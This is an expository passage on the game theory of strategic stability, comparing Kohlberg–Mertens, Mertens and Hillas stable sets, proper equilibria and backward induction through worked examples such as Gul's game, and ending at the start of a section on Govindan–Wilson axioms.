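KM-stable sets exclude dominated strategies, but they can conflict with backward induction, which requires players to choose well at every point of a game tree, including points that equilibrium play never reaches. Kohlberg and Mertens wanted every stable set to contain at least one equilibrium consistent with backward induction. Since their definition uses only the normal form, the natural requirement is that the set contain a proper equilibrium. Fully stable and hyperstable sets always contain one, but some KM-stable sets do not, and in a game due to Faruk Gul this changes the predicted outcome.

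### What a proper equilibrium guarantees in a tree

By Kohlberg and Mertens's Proposition 0, a proper equilibrium of a normal form gives a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that normal form. The proof assumes that players remember what they have seen and done:

1. Take ε-proper profiles that converge to the proper equilibrium. They are completely mixed, so play reaches every information set with positive probability. This determines beliefs and behaviour at each one, and along a subsequence these converge too.
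2. Suppose that at some information set h, action c is not optimal against the others' strategies, however the player continues. Take any plan that can reach h and chooses c there, and replace everything from h onwards with an optimal continuation. The new plan earns strictly more.
3. The old plan therefore has at most ε times the probability of the new one. There are only finitely many plans, so the probability of c at h goes to 0 with ε.
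4. An action that keeps positive probability in the limit must have been optimal along the subsequence. By continuity it is also optimal given the limiting beliefs.

Van Damme's 1984 version of the theorem gives slightly more, a quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for one another's mistakes but not for their own later ones. In an example of Mertens's, two players vote on which of them should make an easy decision that both want to get right. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a coin toss settles who decides. In the only admissible equilibrium, both vote for themselves and then decide correctly. But if players also allow for their own later mistakes, a player who is at least as likely as the other to make one does better by voting for the other.

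The converse of the theorem fails. Hillas and Kohlberg give a game in which (A, V) is quasi-perfect in every tree with this normal form, but not proper:

| | V | Z | W | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Against A, Y is worse for player 2 than W or X, so Y is much rarer than either in an ε-proper profile near (A, V). C and D do better than B only against Y, so player 1 then prefers B to both. This makes C and D much rarer than B, so player 2 prefers Z to V, and V cannot have probability near 1. No tree forces Y to be rarer than both W and X. For instance, if player 2 first decides whether to choose W and then chooses between X and Y, W can be a rarer mistake than Y.

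### Fully stable sets contain a proper equilibrium

Kohlberg and Mertens's Proposition 5 uses a polyhedron on which worse mistakes are automatically rarer. For a player with m pure strategies, each corner assigns them probabilities proportional to 1, ε, ε², …, εᵐ⁻¹ in a different order. The polyhedron consists of all mixtures of these m! corners.

With three strategies and ε = 1/10, the weights are 100/111, 10/111 and 1/111, and the polyhedron is a hexagon. The player's best choices depend on how the payoffs from the three strategies s, t and u compare:

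| Payoffs | Best points of the hexagon, as probabilities of (s, t, u) |
|---|---|
| s > t > u | the corner (100, 10, 1)/111 |
| s = t > u | the edge from (100, 10, 1)/111 to (10, 100, 1)/111 |
| s > t = u | the edge from (100, 10, 1)/111 to (100, 1, 10)/111 |
| s = t = u | the whole hexagon |

In every row, a strategy with a lower payoff has at most a tenth of the probability of one with a higher payoff. The general reason is that if s earns less than t, a corner that gives s more weight than t cannot be optimal, because swapping the two weights gives a better corner. Every optimal corner, and so every mixture of optimal corners, therefore gives s at most ε times the weight of t. This makes an equilibrium of the restricted game ε-proper.

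As ε goes to 0, the polyhedra fill the full strategy sets. By Property F, the restricted games have equilibria that approach the fully stable set K. A subsequence of these equilibria converges to a point of K, and this point is a proper equilibrium.

The argument also applies to hyperstable sets. As ε shrinks, (m − 1)! of the corners converge to each pure strategy, so the restricted game is a small payoff perturbation of an equivalent game that lists each pure strategy (m − 1)! times. Any closed set that is essential in that one equivalent game contains a proper equilibrium. Every component of nonzero index therefore contains a proper equilibrium.

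### Why the proof fails for KM-stable sets

A strategy perturbation restricts a player to a smaller copy of the full strategy set, which for three strategies is a triangle, not a hexagon. If the player intends s, they play t and u by mistake in a fixed ratio, regardless of how much each mistake lowers their payoff. One could try to choose the ratio to suit these losses, but they depend on the equilibrium, which depends on the ratio.

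When a player has only two pure strategies, the polyhedron is a line segment on which each strategy has probability at least ε/(1 + ε), so restricting the player to it is an ordinary strategy perturbation. So if every player in a game has two pure strategies, every KM-stable set contains a proper equilibrium.

### A stable pair that omits the sequential equilibrium

Hillas and Kohlberg take the following game from the 1986 paper. Player 1 can choose T and receive 1 from player 2, or enter a game of matching pennies with stakes of 2. The table shows how much player 2 pays player 1:

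| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 |
| **M** | 2 | −2 |
| **B** | −2 | 2 |

Let p be the probability of L. T guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1, while M gives an expected 4p − 2 and B gives 2 − 4p, so T is a best reply when p is between 1/4 and 3/4. The only equilibria are T paired with a p in this range, because if player 1 put any weight on M or B, one of the columns would give player 1 less than 1.

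If player 1 moves in two steps, first choosing whether to enter, the only sequential equilibrium has p = 1/2, as in ordinary matching pennies. It is also the only proper equilibrium. If p were above 1/2, B would be a worse mistake than M and therefore much rarer. Player 2 would then prefer R, so p would have to be 0. The same argument with M and B exchanged rules out p below 1/2.

KM-stability selects different equilibria. Suppose that M is a likelier mistake than B. Player 2 then prefers R unless player 1 makes up the difference by intentionally playing B. Player 1 will do this only if B's payoff is as high as T's, which requires p = 1/4. If B is the likelier mistake, the same reasoning gives p = 3/4. If both are equally likely, any p from 1/4 to 3/4 is possible. The game's only KM-stable set is therefore the pair of equilibria with p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. At p = 1/4, M's payoff is −1 and B's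 is 1, but in the perturbed game player 1 plays them equally often.

The pair also misses the sequential equilibria of equivalent trees. After entry, give player 1 a further option Y, a lottery that gives the payoffs of T with probability α and those of M otherwise. Y duplicates a mixture, so the reduced normal form stays the same, but now the only sequential equilibrium has

p = (4 − 3α)/(8 − 4α).

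For α = 1/2 this is 5/12, and as α rises from 0 to 1 it falls from 1/2 towards 1/4. A lottery between T and B gives the values between 1/2 and 3/4. A closed solution that is the same for all these trees and contains a sequential equilibrium of each must therefore be the whole segment. *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* (2006) notes more generally that backward induction combined with invariance is more demanding than properness, which covers only trees with the same unreduced normal form.

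Small changes in the tree's payoffs move these points slightly but do not bring the sequential equilibrium into the pair, so the failure does not depend on special payoffs. But the failure concerns only what player 2 would do after entry, and player 1 chooses T in every case.

### Gul's game

In Gul's game, player 3 can choose T, which ends the game with payoffs (0, 0, 2), or enter. After entry, all three players simultaneously choose a or b:

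| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses a | Player 3 chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose a** | 3, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **One chooses a, the other b** | 1, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 5 |
| **Both choose b** | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |

Players 1 and 2 each want to match player 3, who wants them to choose different letters. Let α now be the probability that player 3 chooses a after entering. If α is below 1/3, players 1 and 2 both strictly prefer b, whatever the other does. If it is above 2/3, they both prefer a. In between, they can coordinate on a, coordinate on b, or each play a with probability 2 − 3α. Coordination cannot be part of an equilibrium after entry, because player 3 would always pick the other letter. So in the only equilibrium after entry, all three players choose a and b with equal probability. Player 3 then gets 11/4, which is more than T gives, and therefore enters. Players 1 and 2 each get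 5/4.

In the next pair of equilibria, player 3 chooses T, and players 1 and 2 would both choose a in one equilibrium and both choose b in the other. If player 3 enters only by mistake, α is the share of a among these mistakes. Both choosing a is a strict equilibrium between players 1 and 2 if α is above 1/3, and both choosing b is a strict equilibrium if α is below 2/3. At least one of these conditions always holds, and in either case entering gives player 3 at most 1, so T remains optimal. The pair therefore has Property S. Neither equilibrium can be left out, because α may be close to 0 or to 1, so the pair is KM-stable. Its outcome nevertheless gives all three players less than the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium (the one that is also an equilibrium in every subgame).

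The equilibria with outcome T form two components, each containing one point of the pair. Neither component contains a proper equilibrium, so both have index 0. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is the only other component, so its index is +1 and it is a KM-stable set by itself. So Gul's game has KM-stable sets with different outcomes, and only one of those outcomes is consistent with backward induction.

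This failure also occurs with generic payoffs. The comparisons that support the pair are strict, and the ranges of α overlap between 1/3 and 2/3, so small changes to the payoffs at the tree's endpoints do not affect the argument. The equilibrium after entry moves slightly but remains unique.

Dilmé observes that in games like this, the sequential equilibrium's outcome is the only sequentially stable one. Sequential stability uses separate mistakes at each move, so a player 3 who enters by accident still chooses deliberately between a and b. Player 3 would therefore not choose a often enough for players 1 and 2 to coordinate on it.

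### Why surviving every perturbation is not enough

Govindan and Wilson trace the difficulty to the difference between covering all perturbations and solving a fixed-point problem. Consider all pairs (η, σ), where η is a vector of small mistake probabilities and σ is an equilibrium, near the candidate set, of the game with those mistakes. Property S requires only that every η appear in some pair. To find a proper equilibrium, we need a rule g that assigns to each pair the mistake probabilities that would be appropriate given how much payoff each mistake loses at σ. We then need a pair with η = g(η, σ), so that the actual probabilities are the appropriate ones. If such a pair exists for every continuous rule g, there are ε-proper equilibria near the set.

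In the game with matching pennies, let β be M's share of player 1's mistakes. The equilibrium with p = 3/4 covers values of β up to 1/2, and the one with p = 1/4 covers the rest. But at p = 3/4, M is the less harmful mistake, so β should be close to 1, and at p = 1/4 it should be close to 0. The two equilibria together cover every β, but neither covers the values appropriate to it. The equilibria between them exist when β = 1/2. If we add these, the appropriate share rises continuously with p from near 0 to near 1, and it equals 1/2 at the proper equilibrium, p = 1/2.

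The pair in Gul's game fails in the same way. If players 1 and 2 both choose a, then playing b by mistake lowers player 3's payoff less than playing a, so α should be close to 0, but this equilibrium requires α to be at least 1/3. If they both choose b, α should be close to 1, but it can be at most 2/3.

Requiring stable sets to be connected would exclude both pairs, but connectedness does not guarantee the fixed-point property. The earlier map of a disc, which sends the point at distance r and angle θ to the point at distance r and angle 4 sin θ, covers the whole disc and has a connected domain. Yet it never agrees with the continuous map that sends the same point to the edge of the disc at angle 4r sin θ + π. The two could agree only where r = 1, and there they differ by half a turn. Mertens's 1989 definition therefore combines connectedness with a stronger topological condition.

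### Should a solution have to respect backward induction?

Hillas and Kohlberg report that Kohlberg and Mertens regarded their definition as a first attempt. In 1986, Kohlberg and Mertens said they hoped a modified definition would imply both connectedness and backward induction.

The question is whether a stable set should contain a proper equilibrium in addition to meeting the other requirements. Properness is too weak to replace stability by itself. In the entry game, for example, Out is the outcome of two proper equilibria but fails KM-stability.

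Kaushik Basu, Elchanan Ben-Porath and Philip Reny have questioned backward induction. It assumes that players will behave rationally after any move, even one that a rational player would never make. A player who has just seen such a move has reason to doubt that assumption. Robert Aumann replied in 1995 with a proof that, when players observe all earlier moves, common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. Reny's objection is that rationality cannot remain common knowledge once a player has visibly acted irrationally.

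Selten raised a more practical doubt in 1978 with the chain-store paradox. An incumbent faces a different potential entrant in each of a series of towns. Fighting in the last town is pointless, so fighting in the one before it is too, and by backward induction the incumbent should share every market. Most people still expect it to fight early entrants to deter later ones. Selten concluded that perfect rationality may be a poor guide to behaviour. Others blamed the model and showed that even a tiny chance that the incumbent prefers fighting can make deterrence rational.

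Part of this criticism does not apply to the requirement here, because a stable set only has to *contain* a proper equilibrium. Suppose player 1 can take $1 or pass. Player 2 can then take $2 or pass, after which player 1 can take $4 or leave it, in which case both get $3. Backward induction has each player take the money at the first opportunity. The KM-stable set contains this equilibrium and another in which player 2 would pass with probability 1/4. The second equilibrium is needed because player 1 may have passed by mistake and may be likely to leave the $4 as well. The set therefore includes both an equilibrium that assumes player 1 is rational and one that allows for doubts about it.

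A more radical position is that any equilibrium that is perfect in the normal form is self-enforcing. Hillas and Kohlberg report that Reny, and separately Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine, showed that this follows if an unexpected move can mean that the player who made it is irrational or has payoffs other than those in the model. Every equilibrium in a KM-stable set is perfect in the normal form, so on this view neither counterexample reveals a defect.

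Hillas and Kohlberg defend a limited form of backward induction. They test whether a player would avoid a move by supposing that the player makes it and asking what could reasonably follow. The proposed equilibrium passes if at least one reasonable continuation would make the move not worthwhile, and fails otherwise. The test therefore doesn't require saying exactly what would happen after the move.

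By this test, the two counterexamples differ in importance. In the game with matching pennies, the only equilibrium after entry gives player 1 a payoff of 0, which is less than the 1 from T. T therefore passes, and it matters little that the stable pair omits p = 1/2. In Gul's game, the only equilibrium after entry gives player 3 a payoff of 11/4, which is more than the 2 from T, so T fails. A rational player 3 would enter if everyone expected equilibrium play to follow, so entry in this game is not a sign of irrationality.

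## The definitions of Mertens and Hillas, and the dispute over minimality

Whenever players make mistakes with small enough probabilities, the perturbed game has an equilibrium close to a given KM-stable set, but the set need not be connected. This is how the stable pairs in Gul's game and in the game with matching pennies omit the proper equilibrium. *Stable Equilibria* (Mertens 1989) kept the same mistakes but replaced minimality with connectedness and a topological condition. Hillas (1990) instead kept minimality and changed the perturbations.

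### The graph of equilibria over mistakes

Let η be a vector that gives a minimum probability for each player's pure strategies, with one entry per strategy. Let T_ε be the set of these vectors in which every player's entries have the same sum, at most ε. The graph over T_ε consists of the pairs (η, σ) such that η is in T_ε and σ is an equilibrium when the players must respect the minimum probabilities η. The projection sends (η, σ) to η. Kohlberg and Mertens's structure theorem uses a similar graph over the much larger space of all payoff tables.

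In the game with matching pennies, player 1 can take a certain payoff of 1 (T) or play M or B. A single number β describes the relevant mistakes, where β is M's share of the mistakes that lead to M or B. The graph of p, the probability that player 2 plays L, against β is level at p = 3/4 from β = 0 to β = 1/2, drops vertically to p = 1/4, and is level again until β = 1. The KM-stable pair corresponds to the two level pieces and leaves out the vertical one.

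### Three conditions on the projection

Govindan and Wilson present Mertens's definition as the last of three increasingly strict conditions on how a part X of the graph, close to the candidate set, projects to T_ε.

Kohlberg and Mertens require only that the projection be onto, meaning that at least one point of X lies above each η. The two level pieces meet this condition because together they cover every β.

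A stricter condition is that no continuous deformation can push the projection into the boundary of T_ε while leaving it unchanged above the boundary. In the picture, the boundary consists of β = 0 and β = 1. Without the drop, X is in two pieces, so we can slide the left piece to 0 and the right piece to 1. The drop makes X connected and joins the two ends, so sliding part of X to 0 and the rest to 1 would tear it.

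This condition guarantees a proper equilibrium because the fixed-point problem behind ε-proper equilibria then always has a solution. If a continuous rule g assigns an appropriate share of mistakes to each point of X, then β − g is at most 0 at the left end and at least 0 at the right end. Since X connects the ends, β = g somewhere on X. In higher dimensions the same argument uses a theorem of topology instead of the intermediate value theorem, and gives ε-proper equilibria arbitrarily close to the candidate set.

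Mertens also requires the projection to be nonzero in cohomology. In simple cases this means that the points of X above η, counted with signs, add up to the same nonzero number for every generic η. A curve that joins the two ends of an interval always satisfies this condition, because it crosses above each generic β one more time from left to right than from right to left. So we cannot distinguish this condition from the previous one in the one-dimensional picture.

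The two conditions differ only when X has more dimensions than T_ε. Heinz Hopf found a map from the three-dimensional sphere to the two-dimensional sphere that cannot be deformed to a constant. If we extend this map to the balls inside the spheres, no deformation can push the extended map into the boundary, but it is zero in cohomology.

Such maps are why the weaker condition does not guarantee invariance. A duplicate strategy has its own minimum probability, so it adds a dimension to T_ε and to X. Twice the Hopf map cannot be deformed to a constant map, but it can be once both spheres gain a dimension. A map that is nonzero in cohomology stays nonzero however many dimensions we add, so Mertens's condition gives the same answer in equivalent games.

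### Which numbers to count with

The signed count can use ordinary integers or remainders after division by a fixed number. The choice affects whether decomposition holds, which requires that when two unrelated games are played side by side, the solutions are exactly the products of the two games' separate solutions. Counts multiply when we take products of sets. If we counted with remainders after division by 6, sets with counts 2 and 3 would both be stable, but their product would have count 6, which leaves remainder 0, so it would not be stable.

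To avoid this, we need a number system in which nonzero numbers never multiply to zero. In the second part of *Stable Equilibria* (1991), Mertens showed that decomposition leaves only the p-stable sets, where p is zero or a prime. For a prime p, we count with remainders after division by p, and for p = 0, we use rational numbers.

The game of Hauk and Hurkens in which the Out component has index +2 shows how p can affect the solution. Every generic mixture of mistakes leaves two equilibria near the component, each with index +1. When M is the most likely mistake, player 2 plays L and R with probability 1/2 each in one equilibrium, and C with probability 1/3 and R with probability 2/3 in the other. As the most likely mistake changes from M to T to B and back to M, each equilibrium changes continuously into the other. The two therefore belong to a single connected part of the graph, with a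 count of 2, so the component contains a 0-stable set but no 2-stable one. Govindan and Wilson see no intuitive reason to reject a set because its count is even, and use 0-stability. Below, "Mertens-stable" means 0-stable.

In their version of the full definition, a set of equilibria is Mertens-stable if some closed part X of the graph has these properties:

- The set consists of the equilibria in X at which all minimum probabilities are zero.
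- Near these equilibria, the part of X above the interior of T_ε is connected and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the set.
- The projection of X to T_ε is nonzero in cohomology with rational coefficients.

### What minimality does

Without minimality, Kohlberg and Mertens's definition would accept the set of all equilibria of any game, including any in dominated strategies, because that set always has Property S. Minimality makes every point of a KM-stable set a limit of equilibria with vanishing mistakes, and therefore admissible. Mertens's definition does not need minimality for this, because the second property above already makes every point of a stable set such a limit.

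Minimality also removes points needed only for exceptional mistakes, which is how it disconnects sets. In the game with matching pennies it removes the drop, because at β = 1/2 either endpoint would work in its place.

*On the Finiteness of Stable Sets* (Hillas, Vermeulen and Jansen, 1996) gives a three-player game in which the same thing happens on a larger scale. Player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 chooses L or R. Player 1 earns 1 from (T, L) or (B, R) and 0 otherwise. Player 3 earns 1 from W and 0 from C or E, and so always intends to play W. Player 2 earns 1 from (B, L) if player 3 plays C by mistake, 1 from (T, R) if player 3 plays E by mistake, and 0 otherwise.

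Let κ be C's share of player 3's mistakes. Player 2 is indifferent when player 1 plays T with probability κ, and player 1 is willing to mix only if player 2 plays L and R equally often. As κ varies, player 1's probability of T has to take every value between 0 and 1. Every KM-stable set must therefore contain the whole segment on which player 2 mixes evenly and player 3 plays W.

It must also contain two isolated points. If κ is smaller than player 1's minimum probability of T, player 2 prefers R even when player 1 plays B as often as possible. The perturbed game's only equilibrium is then close to (B, R, W). If 1 − κ is smaller than player 1's minimum probability of B, the only equilibrium is close to (T, L, W). The game's only KM-stable set is the segment together with these two points, so it is infinite and disconnected.

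Two more segments of perfect equilibria join the points to the rest. On one, player 1 plays B and player 2 plays L with a probability from 0 to 1/2. On the other, player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L with a probability from 1/2 to 1. These equilibria arise only when κ or 1 − κ exactly equals the relevant minimum probability, so minimality excludes them. The only Mertens-stable set is the connected set of all perfect equilibria, which includes them. Hillas's definition gives the same set.

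Jansen, Jurg and Borm proved in 1994 that KM-stable sets are always finite in two-player games. In such a game, player 2's actual strategy must make player 1 indifferent among the strategies that player 1 intends to use. These indifference conditions are linear equations with the original payoffs as coefficients. As the mistakes vanish, the solutions we need can approach only finitely many points, one for each combination of strategies in use. In the three-player game, player 2's payoffs depend on the ratio of player 3's mistakes, which can take any value however small the mistakes are.

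Dropping minimality also has a drawback, since one solution can then contain another. Take the one-player game in which T and B both give a payoff of 0. Each mixture is Mertens-stable by itself, because intending it is optimal whatever the mistakes, and the whole segment is Mertens-stable as well. Govindan and Wilson (2002) proved in *Maximal stable sets of two-player games* that if a connected component of the perfect equilibria of a two-player game contains a Mertens-stable set, then the whole component is Mertens-stable, which is as large as such a set can be. In a generic tree, the extra points don't change the predicted outcome, because a connected set of equilibria has only one outcome, but they make the prediction less exact about what players would do off the path of play.

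Other work keeps the 1986 perturbations but does not require minimality. *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* uses KM-stability in this looser sense and adds conditions that ensure an equilibrium consistent with backward induction is present.

### Hillas's definition

In *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Hillas (1990) perturbs the best-reply correspondence BR directly. BR assigns to each profile ρ the set BR(ρ) of all profiles in which every player replies optimally to ρ. Its fixed points, the profiles that belong to their own set of best replies, are the equilibria. A perturbation replaces each set BR(ρ) with another closed convex set close to it. As with BR, if a sequence of profiles converges and a sequence of replies to them also converges, the limit of the replies must be a reply to the limit profile. Hillas looks for a minimal closed set of equilibria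 such that every sufficiently small perturbation of this kind has a fixed point near the set.

Small mistakes are a special case. If the players intend σ but play a completely mixed τ with probability δ, their actual play is ρ = (1 − δ)σ + δτ. In an equilibrium σ is a best reply to ρ, so ρ is a fixed point of the correspondence

ρ ↦ (1 − δ)BR(ρ) + δτ.

For each ρ, this moves the set of best replies by only a small multiple of δ.

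A small change in payoffs can move the set of best replies far. When T and B pay the same, the best replies form the whole segment between them. Raising T's payoff slightly leaves only T, which is far from B. Hillas compares the old and new sets of replies at each profile separately, so this change does not count as a small perturbation. If a perturbation counted as small whenever every new pair of a profile and a reply lay close to some old pair, small payoff changes would qualify, and the inadmissible equilibria of hyperstable sets would return. Hillas shows that there is little freedom in how to measure closeness if the definition is to have all the properties that Kohlberg and Mertens wanted.

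Here minimal sets are connected, because the perturbation can differ from one profile to another. Suppose a minimal set consisted of two separate closed pieces. Neither piece would be robust by itself, so for each piece some small perturbation would leave no fixed point near it. We could use the first perturbation near the first piece and the second near the other, changing gradually back to BR in between. The combined perturbation would be small and have no fixed point near either piece, which contradicts the robustness of the whole set. Strategy perturbations cannot be combined in this way, because each uses the same δ and τ at every profile.

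Some of the original proofs contained errors. In 2001, *On the Relation Among Some Definitions of Strategic Stability* corrected several of them using a new definition equivalent to a variant of Hillas's. It also showed that Hillas's requirement is weaker than those in Mertens's various definitions, so every Mertens-stable set satisfies it.

Hillas's stable sets can also violate Mertens's invariance condition, even in a slightly weakened form, as Vermeulen and Jansen (2001) showed with an example in *An ordinal selection of stable sets in the sense of Hillas*. They also showed that one can select invariant solutions from the sets that satisfy Hillas's robustness requirement. The failure therefore comes from his choice of the minimal sets, not from the requirement itself.

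Mertens's own definition can also be stated in terms of best replies, as Govindan and Mertens (2004), in *An equivalent definition of stable Equilibria*, showed. The idea is to ask which mistakes would explain a given pair of actual play ρ and intended reply σ. Solving ρ = (1 − δ)σ + δτ for τ gives

τ = σ + (ρ − σ)/δ.

This formula defines a map on pairs consisting of a strategy profile and a best reply to it, and the topological condition applies to this map. Both definitions therefore use perturbations of the same object, but they differ in how robust the equilibria must be to these perturbations.

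### Keeping minimality with more mistakes

In *Strategic stability of equilibria*, Grigis De Stefano (2014) keeps both minimality and mistakes in strategies when defining F-stable sets. A player chooses an intended pure strategy, played with probability 1 − ε, and one of several possible mistakes, played with probability ε. The available mistakes are the same whatever the player intends, so there is never a reason to intend a dominated strategy. In Kohlberg and Mertens's fully stable sets, the available mistakes can depend on the intended strategy, so a player can have a reason to intend a dominated one.

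Every F-stable set contains a proper equilibrium. The proof is like the one for fully stable sets, with one available mistake for each ordering of a player's pure strategies.

In the game with matching pennies, this definition restores the whole segment. Suppose that player 1 can choose between two mistakes, which play (T, M, B) with probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Both give player 1 the same payoff when p = 0.4. If p were higher, player 1 would choose the mistake with more weight on M, and player 2 would prefer R. Player 1 could offset this by intending B, but would be willing to do so only if p were at most 1/4. If p were lower than 0.4, player 1 would choose the mistake with more weight on B, and player 2 would prefer L. Player 1 could offset this by intending M, but only if p were at least 3/4. So p = 0.4 is the only equilibrium that remains. For each of the other points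 between 1/4 and 3/4, another pair of mistakes leaves that point as the only equilibrium, so even a minimal set must contain all of them.

The drawback appears when one player acts at two places in a game tree and no single play can reach both. Replacing this player with two agents should not change the solution, since the agents' choices never interact. But if the player has two mistakes to choose from, each agent also has two, and the agents can combine them in four ways. This changes the set of perturbed games and can change the F-stable sets. Philip Reny had reached a similar definition in unpublished work. Grigis De Stefano also proposes testing sets in larger games with added dominated strategies, but the simplest version of this idea can force equilibria from different components into one solution.

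The title of Govindan (1995), *Every Stable Set Contains a Fully Stable Set*, is easy to misread because Hillas called sets of the F-stable type "fully stable". "Stable" there means Mertens-stable, and "fully stable" cannot have its 1986 meaning, which requires Property F. In Kohlberg and Mertens's circle game, (t, L) is the only admissible equilibrium, so {(t, L)} is the only Mertens-stable set, but it does not have Property F. Under Hillas's later meaning, the theorem is that every Mertens-stable set contains a minimal robust set, so someone who insists on minimality can choose a smaller solution within Mertens's.

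### Components of nonzero index contain Mertens-stable sets

The index of a component is the degree of a projection too, as Govindan and colleagues explain, but from the graph of equilibria over payoff tables. Since mistakes amount to special payoff changes, a nonzero index carries over to the smaller graph:

1. Let C be a component of index c ≠ 0, and choose a neighbourhood of C that contains no other equilibria. For every small η, the indices of the equilibria that remain in the neighbourhood add up to c.
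2. This part of the graph over T_ε therefore has signed count c, so its projection is nonzero in cohomology.
3. Polynomial inequalities define the graph, so above the interior of T_ε this part has only finitely many connected pieces if ε is small. Their counts add up to c, so at least one piece has a nonzero count.
4. As the mistakes vanish, the limits of the equilibria in that piece form a Mertens-stable set inside C.

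Every game has a component of nonzero index, and every such component contains a Mertens-stable set. Every Mertens-stable set has Property S, so by Zorn's lemma it contains a KM-stable set. It also contains a proper equilibrium.

### What a component of index 0 can contain

Step 3 leaves a possibility open when c = 0. The pieces might have counts +1 and −1, in which case each would give a Mertens-stable set even though the total is zero. This happens in van Damme's game, where player 1 can stay out or play U or D:

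| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Out is a best reply when player 2 plays C with probability between 1/3 and 2/3. U ties with Out at 1/3, and D ties with Out at 2/3. Let β now be U's share of player 1's mistakes.

In the KM-stable pair described earlier, player 2 mixes L and C. C has probability 1/3 in the equilibrium that remains when β is below 2/3, and 2/3 in the one that remains when β is above 2/3. At β = 2/3, where U is twice as likely as D, every probability from 1/3 to 2/3 occurs in equilibrium. These equilibria form one connected curve above the interval from β = 0 to β = 1, and the corresponding segment of the Out component is Mertens-stable.

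Equilibria in which player 2 mixes C and R form another such curve. On this curve D must be twice as likely as U, so the switch happens at β = 1/3. This gives a second Mertens-stable segment in the same component. Shapley's formula gives index −1 for the equilibria on the L–C curve and +1 for those on the C–R curve, which agrees with the component's index of 0. In 1994 Ritzberger thought it likely that Mertens-stable sets lie only in components of nonzero index, but this game is a counterexample.

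The two curves never meet, because no mistake can make all three columns equally good. Other equilibria with outcome Out join the two segments, but they are not perfect and do not survive any small mistake. The index applies to the whole component, so the two segments cancel.

A small change in payoffs removes both. Suppose player 2's payoffs at (Out, L) and (Out, R) each rise by ε > 0. Player 2 will now use C only if U is likely enough to make C better than R and D is likely enough to make C better than L. But player 1 cannot use U, D and Out together, since U ties with Out only if C has probability 1/3, and D ties with Out only if C has probability 2/3. Player 2 therefore never uses C near the Out component, and player 1 leaves Out. The component is therefore not even essential in the original table.

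No mistake by player 1 has the same effect. If U and D occur with probabilities u and d, then L gives player 2 3u, R gives 3d and C gives 2u + 2d, apart from what player 2 gets after Out. The payoffs from L and R add up to 3(u + d), which is less than twice the payoff from C, so C is always better than at least one of them, whereas the payoff change makes it worse than both. If only mistakes need considering, there is no reason to reject Out here.

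The game in which Hauk and Hurkens found an essential component of index 0 behaves in the opposite way:

| Out component of | Essential in the original table | Contains a KM-stable set | Contains a Mertens-stable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| the entry game | no | no | no |
| van Damme's game | no | yes | yes |
| the Hauk-Hurkens game | yes | yes | no |

In the Hauk-Hurkens game, if T, M and B are equally likely mistakes, each column gives player 2 a total of 6 from the three rows. Slight departures from equal likelihood can therefore produce every pattern of small differences between the columns that payoff changes in the Out row could. Neighbouring corners of the hexagon of Out equilibria join up all the way round, so the graph above the interior of T_ε is a single connected piece. Each generic mixture of mistakes leaves two or four equilibria, whose indices add to 0. The piece has count 0,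 and no smaller part of it has a nonzero count, so the component contains no Mertens-stable set. It contains a KM-stable set because every small mistake still leaves an equilibrium nearby.

### When the definitions select the same outcomes

Mertens's and Hillas's definitions select the same outcomes in game trees with generic payoffs, because requiring that the projection cannot be deformed into the boundary then gives the same outcomes as requiring that it is nonzero in cohomology. If we describe strategies by the probabilities they give to actions in the tree, the relevant part of the graph has the same dimension as the set of perturbations. By Hopf's theorem, a projection with signed count zero can then be deformed into the boundary. The stable sets themselves may still differ at parts of the tree that play does not reach.

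The choice of p still matters in generic trees. Govindan and Wilson note that every p-stable set in such trees is also 0-stable, but for each prime p some 0-stable sets are not p-stable. The game with index +2 is an example for p = 2, and small changes in its payoffs do not change the index.

Mertens wrote that the 1989 definition "typically" gives the same solutions as the 1986 one, except in "made up" examples. Gul's game is an exception in which player 3's outcome T comes from a KM-stable set but not from a Mertens-stable one, and this remains true after any small enough change in the payoffs. So although the definitions of Mertens and Hillas agree for generic payoffs, both can still differ from the 1986 definition.

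## Axioms that select stable sets or components of nonzero index

Kohlberg and Mertens judged their definitions by a list of requirements, including existence, invariance, admissibility, iterated dominance and backward induction. They thought these requirements should follow from axioms about how a single rational person makes decisions, but in 1986 they did not feel ready to propose any axioms. Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson developed such axioms in papers from 2006, 2012 and 2025. One group of axioms selects Mertens-stable sets, and a stronger group selects components of nonzero index.

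### Why invariance and sequential equilibrium are not enough

Axioms for stability should imply that every acceptable solution is stable. *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria* reports that Kohlberg and Mertens argued in an appendix that this implication fails if backward induction only requires a solution to contain a sequential equilibrium.

A game with a dummy player, whose choice affects nobody else, shows why. Players 1 and 2 each choose Stay, for a payoff of 1, or Slip, for a payoff of 0. Player 3, the dummy, chooses L or R. Player 3 gets 1 from L if only player 1 slips, 1 from R if only player 2 slips, and 0 otherwise.

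In equilibrium, players 1 and 2 both stay, and player 3 may mix L and R in any proportion. Player 3 prefers L if player 1 is more likely to deviate by mistake, and R if player 2 is. A set that is stable against all small mistakes must therefore contain both the equilibrium with L and the one with R.

Yet the equilibrium with L is admissible by itself and gives a sequential equilibrium in every equivalent tree. Sequential equilibrium does not limit how likely one player's mistakes are relative to another's, so we can always suppose that player 1's mistakes are far more likely than player 2's. Adding duplicate strategies does not rule out L, since they only give each player more ways to make the same mistakes. Iterated dominance does reject L as a solution by itself, because R weakly dominates L once we delete player 1's Slip. But iterated dominance is one of the properties the axioms were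 supposed to explain.

### A strong form of backward induction

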